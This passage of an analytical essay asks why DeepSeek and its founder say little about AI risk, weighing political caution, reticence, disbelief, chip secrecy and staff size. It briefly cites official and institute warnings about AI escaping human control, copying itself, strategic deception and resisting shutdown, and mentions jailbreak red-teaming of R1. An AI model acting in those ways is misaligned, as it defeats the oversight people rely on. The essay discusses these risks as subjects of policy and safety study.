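On 15 September Liu published a second post, saying that he had not set out to write about how unlikeable Anthropic was and that the views were only his own. Colleagues may have asked him to clarify, especially since DeepSeek was preparing to go public, or he may have been tired of seeing his thoughts about work reduced to one line about Hitler. iNews24 does not report that he withdrew anything.

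### What the two cases have in common, and what they don't

| | Liang's talk | Liu's post |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The founder, who controls the company | A researcher on his own blog |
| How the public came to read it | Somebody leaked it | He published it |
| Main subjects | The route to AGI, prices, chips | Lost work, concentrated power, competition |
| Mood | Hopeful about AI, frank about China's weakness | Gloomy about AI |
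| Who comes off badly | Huawei's chips, Zhipu, and DeepSeek for its reliance on Nvidia | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Known cost | A funding round paused for some weeks and a listing put back | None, apart from a clarification |

The best evidence that chips are a more sensitive subject in China than the dangers of AI is Liang's transcript, but it is inconclusive. In the same leaked remarks to investors, he discussed chips and forecast AI that replaces workers everywhere and designs its own successors. Bloomberg reported that he was upset about the exposure of his remarks on Nvidia and the American lead. He had presented self-improving AI as good news, though, so the leak would have been a much better test if he had told investors that it might end badly.

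Chinese executives could talk publicly about chips in general. In January, Justin Lin of Alibaba and Tang Jie of Zhipu had blamed the shortage for China's lag in front of an audience in Beijing, with no reported penalty. The leak was probably sensitive because it showed a national champion admitting that it still depended on Nvidia and had ways to get hardware that others couldn't. That admission risked a reaction from Washington at least as much as from Beijing, since American officials could respond by tightening export controls. If so, the leak shows little about what the Chinese state will tolerate.

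Liu's case suggests another explanation, that a gloomy Chinese text about AI is safer if its villains are American. A state-owned outlet surely found it easier to be kind to a post attacking Anthropic than it would have to one attacking Alibaba. But Liu doesn't seem to have planned this. If Zhang has the date right, Liu published a day before the foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering, so he wasn't repeating its line. Zhang considers the anger sincere and increasingly common. Chinese engineers used to think that they and their American counterparts wanted the same things, and are now discovering that some Americans believe they are fighting a new Cold War. The attack on Anthropic may have protected Liu even if he didn't intend it to, but in that case it is odd that he played it down two days later, when it should have been the safest thing he had written.

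Chen Deli's gloomy forecast about jobs, which he gave at Wuzhen, is another reason to doubt that blaming an American company matters. He apparently blamed none and still went on speaking for DeepSeek, although the official setting may have protected him. Settling the question would require a post like Liu's, from someone equally junior, that blamed a Chinese company or nobody.

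## Why has DeepSeek said so little about risk?

DeepSeek's staff have talked publicly about lost jobs, and Liang talked to investors for hours about chips and prices. None of them has said much about AI escaping human control. At least five explanations are worth testing:

- Liang and his staff expect a penalty from the state if they talk, or have orders not to.
- Liang dislikes publicity and always has.
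- He and his colleagues sincerely believe that an AI takeover is not a pressing danger.
- They are guarding secrets about chips and training methods, so they avoid conversations that might lead there.
- DeepSeek is a small research group in which nobody's job is to write about policy or talk to the public.

Several of these could be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | When the silence should begin | Subjects that should be missing | Other firms that should be quiet |
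|---|---|---|---|
| Political caution | When DeepSeek became politically important, or earlier if the crackdown had already frightened Liang | Whatever officials dislike | Chinese firms, above all the most favoured |
| Dislike of publicity | From the start | All of them | Firms with equally private founders |
| Disbelief in takeover | From the start | Takeover, but not jobs or misuse | Firms in any country whose leaders are sceptical |
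| Secrecy | After the American chip controls of 2022 | Chips, data and methods | Firms with disputed hardware |
| Small staff | From the start, easing as the company grows | Anything that takes specialists' time, such as a risk framework | Small firms, but not large ones |

### How official favour can make a firm quieter

DeepSeek may be politically cautious even though the state celebrates it. The state's favour probably makes a penalty less likely, but it also gives the company more to lose if one comes.

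Suppose an executive gains 1 unit from a public remark about AI risk, perhaps because it improves his reputation. Before his company wins official favour, the remark has a 10% chance of bringing a penalty that would make him lose 8 units. The expected loss is 0.10 × 8 = 0.8, which is less than the gain, so he speaks. After the company wins favour, officials are more patient with him and the chance halves to 5%. But he now has state customers, state investors and a share listing to protect, so a penalty would make him lose 30 units. The expected loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, which is more than the gain, so he stays silent.

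These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. An executive can be less likely to be penalized than before and still have more reason to keep quiet, because his expected loss rises whenever the possible loss grows by a larger factor than the chance of a penalty shrinks. With 30 units at stake, the chance of a penalty would have to fall below about 3.3% before he spoke again.

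Liang did come to have more at stake. By late February 2025, at least 13 city governments and 10 state-owned energy companies said they were using DeepSeek's models, according to *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025), a Reuters story in Dawn. In July 2026, Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026) put his fortune at $36 billion, more than double the figure before the first funding round.

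He could also lose customers abroad by talking about risk. In early 2025 he was wary of investors linked to the government, because he thought ties to Beijing would make foreigners less willing to adopt his models (The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money*, citing the Wall Street Journal). Countries including South Korea and Italy were already removing DeepSeek's app from their app stores over privacy concerns. If he said his models might be dangerous, he would give foreign regulators another reason to restrict them.

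Liang may also have had less to gain from speaking publicly. Kevin Xu told ChinaTalk that Liang's rare interviews always included a pitch to recruits. After R1 made Liang famous, he presumably needed interviews less for recruiting.

The example applies only to remarks that carry some real chance of a penalty, though. By late 2025 official documents discussed loss of control, so a general remark on the subject may have carried almost no chance of one.

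### A quiet founder before February 2025

Liang was reticent long before he met Xi. In July 2024, *Unveiling DeepSeek* (Yu, 2024) introduced his second interview by calling the company perhaps the most unassuming of China's seven major model start-ups. A former employer described him as "low-key and introverted", according to Dawn. When R1 made him famous in January 2025, reporters had only two interviews to quote.

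Xu traces the habit to finance. Liang greatly admires Jim Simons, the founder of Renaissance Technologies, one of the most successful and secretive hedge funds ever. He wrote the foreword to the Chinese edition of a biography of Simons. A fund that trades on mathematical models loses its advantage if rivals learn them, so Liang also had a commercial reason to be discreet.

DeepSeek has been both shy of publicity and careless about it. It released V3 the day after Christmas, and Xu joked that anyone in charge of public relations should be fired for choosing that date.

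Liang's silence about danger also began before the symposium, though the symposium may have prolonged it. Danger does not appear to have been a theme of either interview, and he had little official favour to lose in 2023 and 2024.

Political caution could also predate the symposium. High-Flyer spent 1.2 billion yuan on two computing clusters in 2020 and 2021, and the second had around 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. A person with direct knowledge of officials' thinking told Reuters that securities regulators wanted to know why a hedge fund needed so many chips and how the chips would affect the market. The regulators decided not to intervene. A later crackdown on funds like High-Flyer gave Liang another reason to avoid attention.

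Official pressure may still have made DeepSeek quieter in 2025. Liang's two interviews were fourteen months apart, and he does not seem to have given another in the more than two years since. Nine days after the symposium, Reuters reported that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to engage with the media without approval. Authorities had also asked Liang to keep a low profile because they worried that too much hype would draw unnecessary attention.

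The Reuters report is the most direct evidence for political caution, but it relies on one unnamed person familiar with official thinking. Three government bodies did not respond to Reuters, which gave no date for the instruction. The reported worry was about hype, with no mention of AI's dangers. If the report is right, officials restricted DeepSeek's access to the press while celebrating the company, and any warning about AI would have needed approval, like any other statement. Chen Deli's appearance at a government conference that November is compatible with such a rule.

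### Candour about chips, silence about takeover

If Liang says little about risk only because he dislikes publicity, he should talk about it more freely when he expects none. His leaked talk to investors is the closest thing to a test. He was blunt about Nvidia, Huawei and "noncompliant chips", all of which could have got him into trouble, yet the dangers of AGI never came up. If he had avoided AGI out of fear, he would surely have been more careful about the hardware too. He may have thought investors were the wrong audience for a warning, but it is at least as likely that AI takeover didn't seem important enough to mention.

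Chen's choice of subject at Wuzhen also fits disbelief better than fear. Two months earlier, the second version of the national safety framework had warned that AI might gain "self-awareness", escape human control and seek outside resources to copy itself, according to Chang and Hsiao. Chen could have repeated that warning with official backing. Instead he talked about mass job losses, which Thorbecke considered the more sensitive subject in Beijing. But he was answering a question about DeepSeek's success, so this single reply is weak evidence.

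Liang's plan to publish the weights of even his strongest models may be better evidence of what he thinks about risk than anything he or Chen has said. If he feared that such a model might escape control but was afraid to say so, he could keep it on his own servers and give a commercial reason that no official would question.

Secrecy explains much less, though DeepSeek does have reasons to avoid questions about hardware. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in mainland China, in apparent breach of American export controls. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips and credit Huawei instead, according to BusinessWorld's version of the story. The accusation comes from a rival government, and the story relies on that official's word. DeepSeek is also secretive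 about its training data.

But the company publishes its weights and much of its method, and it could report whether a model resists being shut down without revealing which chips trained it. Liang has also talked about hardware before. In July 2024 he told his interviewer that the problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. The best argument that secrecy explains the silence is that almost any interviewer would now ask where DeepSeek gets its chips. Liang can avoid that question only by avoiding interviews, so he doesn't discuss other subjects either.

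### Zhipu, Alibaba and Mistral

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison with other companies. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table compares DeepSeek with Zhipu (listed under its international name, Z.ai), Alibaba's cloud division, and Mistral, a French company that also publishes open weights.

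| | DeepSeek | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | F | D− | D− | F |
| Answered the institute's survey | No | Yes | No | No |
| Published tests of its main model for hacking, automated AI research and scheming | None | A hacking score, not presented as a risk test | None | None |
| Leaders' statements on extreme risks | None from Liang | Some | Rare | Dismissive |

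The grades partly measure how willing a company is to deal with the institute, which gives credit for answering its survey and endorsing its own 2025 statement on superintelligence. The other rows are more useful here.

Zhipu is the strongest counterexample to the idea that political caution explains DeepSeek's silence. It works under the same government and the same rules, yet its chief executive and chief scientist have both acknowledged extreme risks. A general fear of the Chinese state should have silenced them too. Official favour could still have made DeepSeek more fearful than Zhipu, which apparently had nobody at the symposium and was never celebrated in the same way. But we can't separate the effect of favour from the personalities of the people in charge by comparing only two companies.

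A company can neglect AI risk because its leaders don't take it seriously. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who has no Chinese officials to fear, has said that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics". Liang has never said anything so dismissive, so the comparison shows only that disbelief is a realistic possibility at DeepSeek.

Both companies are also behind the American leaders, which may matter more than their nationality. In The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan says he thinks some Chinese start-ups reason that they can release a model without worrying much, because an American company has usually released one of similar ability months earlier, people have had time to break its safeguards, and nothing terrible has followed. He compares this to Meta's attitude when it published its Llama models.

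This is a milder kind of disbelief. On this view, the danger is real, but more advanced labs will run into it first. That reasoning would no longer hold if DeepSeek caught up with them. It also overlooks the fact that DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and cannot recall them if something goes wrong.

Nathan also had the impression that China's large technology companies did more safety work than its start-ups, possibly because they had more to lose by displeasing the government. Having more to lose keeps the executive in the invented example quiet, but it may also lead a company to test its models more thoroughly, even if it tells nobody the results.

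### Is the company too small?

DeepSeek had about 130 employees in March 2025, according to The Decoder. Most of them were researchers, and it is unsurprising that nobody on such a small staff wrote essays on the future of humanity. The small staff may also help explain why the company wrote a long report on R1's safety when *Nature* was going to publish it, but did not write even a section on V4's safety.

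This explanation has weakened as the company has grown. By the spring of 2026 the research and engineering staff alone was about twice that size. TechNode reports that DeepSeek has since advertised for staff, including electrical and air-conditioning engineers, to plan, build and run data centres of up to gigawatt scale in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab. A company hiring for projects like these can afford to employ two or three people to write a risk framework.

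DeepSeek also had someone working on policy by September 2025, when its head of AI governance spoke about ethical guardrails at an open-source conference, according to the Future of Life Institute, though Reuters counted Chen's talk that November as the company's first public appearance since the symposium. The institute saw DeepSeek's researchers and policy teams engaging "a little more" with existential risk, but its examples concern jobs and ethics. Alibaba has far more staff and its leaders rarely discuss extreme risks either, which is another reason to doubt that DeepSeek has said so little because it is small.

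### Who sees the results of safety tests

Some of DeepSeek's silence may be about test results more than opinions. When the press reported DeepSeek's unpublished risk evaluation in September 2025, experts said that Beijing was alert to threats from AI and that Chinese companies generally kept their findings confidential to avoid damaging market confidence, Chang and Hsiao report. Sarah Sun, director of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk reports partly to help them raise money. In China, a company whose model is seen as risky has trouble winning over regulators and investors.

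None of these experts cited an order to keep findings secret, and a company could follow this logic without one. Chinese regulators review AI services before the public can use them. For roughly six months in 2023, according to The Cognitive Revolution, they did not allow companies to launch chatbots while officials wrote the standards. An executive who remembers that delay has reason not to publicize a bad result, even if he doesn't fear prison.

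The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, publishes its safety results in a way that supports the experts' view. In July 2025 it released safety evaluations of 15 models, two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, notes in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that the academy anonymised most of its results. It reported, for example, that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often under attack.

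Ding also points to an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. She explained that Chinese rules for the most advanced AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". Under such rules, a company that finds something alarming can meet its obligations by telling officials, and the public may never hear about it.

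Secrecy is far from complete, however. The academy named R1 when it reported, with Ant Group, that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assesses seven kinds of risk, including biological and chemical risks, strategic deception and AI research that runs out of control. Concordia AI runs a public website in Chinese and English that scores 47 models on several risks, including loss of control. Concordia also found that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model, though not with every release.

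So research institutes can publish worrying findings about other people's models, and companies sometimes publish findings about their own, as DeepSeek did in *Nature*. The preference for confidentiality probably helps explain why DeepSeek has not released the other evaluation. But it is a poor explanation for why Liang has never said whether he thinks AGI is dangerous, since a general opinion would not reveal any test results.

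### A visitor's account from June 2026

One direct answer comes from a June 2026 account of a visit to DeepSeek. Employees reportedly told the visitor that they worried about losing their jobs to AI but not about AI taking over, and that they did no red-teaming.

This is weak evidence. The original post is gone, and its text survives in a comment on an online forum. It is hard to confirm who wrote it, whom the visitor met or whether the comment reproduces the post accurately. The deletion proves little, because people remove posts for many reasons, including a promise to their hosts.

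The red-teaming claim is also wrong if it refers to the company's whole history. For the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's researchers attacked R1 with jailbreaks, which is red-teaming in the ordinary sense. The employees may have meant that their own team did none, or that nobody had done any for V4. They may have been thinking of tests for abilities such as self-copying, which were missing from the *Nature* paper too. It is also possible that the visitor misunderstood them.

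The part about jobs is easier to believe but adds little, because Chen had made a similar forecast in public and Liu Shengyu would write about losing his own craft that September. The remark about takeover would be the most valuable part if true, because it is the only reported statement from DeepSeek employees that they don't fear one. But this account is the only source for it, and the account's other striking claim is at best incomplete.

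### Ranking the explanations

Liang's dislike of publicity is the best-supported explanation. It predates DeepSeek's fame, several people who knew or studied him have described it, and it accounts for most of his silence on every subject. But it doesn't explain why he didn't mention AI's dangers in a long private talk, or why his colleagues have written so little about them.

Disbelief ranks second among the explanations, and it best explains why DeepSeek doesn't discuss AI takeover. The investor talk, Chen's choice of topic and the plan to publish the strongest models all suggest disbelief. The visitor's account does too, but the ranking would be the same without it. "Disbelief" may be slightly too strong a word, since Liang could think that loss of control is possible but distant, like the state-affiliated think tank described in AI Safety in China.

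Political caution ranks third. It probably lengthened Liang's silence after February 2025 and may have kept test results private, and the reported limits on travel show that favour came with controls. But the main evidence for an order is a single anonymous source, and Liang took larger political risks when he talked about chips. The small staff ranks fourth because it was a good reason in 2024 but is a poor one now. Secrecy about chips and methods ranks last because it explains DeepSeek's silence on other subjects better than its silence on risk.

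Disbelief and political caution are close enough in likelihood that new evidence could reverse their order. The contents of the unpublished evaluation would help most. If DeepSeek tested carefully for deception, self-copying and resistance to shutdown, its leaders take loss of control more seriously than they let on, and something is stopping them from saying so. If the evaluation covered only rumours and fraud, disbelief becomes more likely. Former employees who now live outside China could describe what colleagues said privately about AI takeover. It would also help to know how many people and how much computing power DeepSeek devotes to controlling its models, because it could be working on the risk even if its leaders don't dare to discuss it publicly.

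In November 2026 *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival, which may provide a further test. The warning gave executives about as much political cover as they are likely to get. If fear had been holding DeepSeek back, its staff should begin to discuss the subject over the following months, at least in technical papers, where Liang's shyness matters least. If they still write about reward hacking purely as an engineering problem a year later, disbelief will be a much better explanation than fear.
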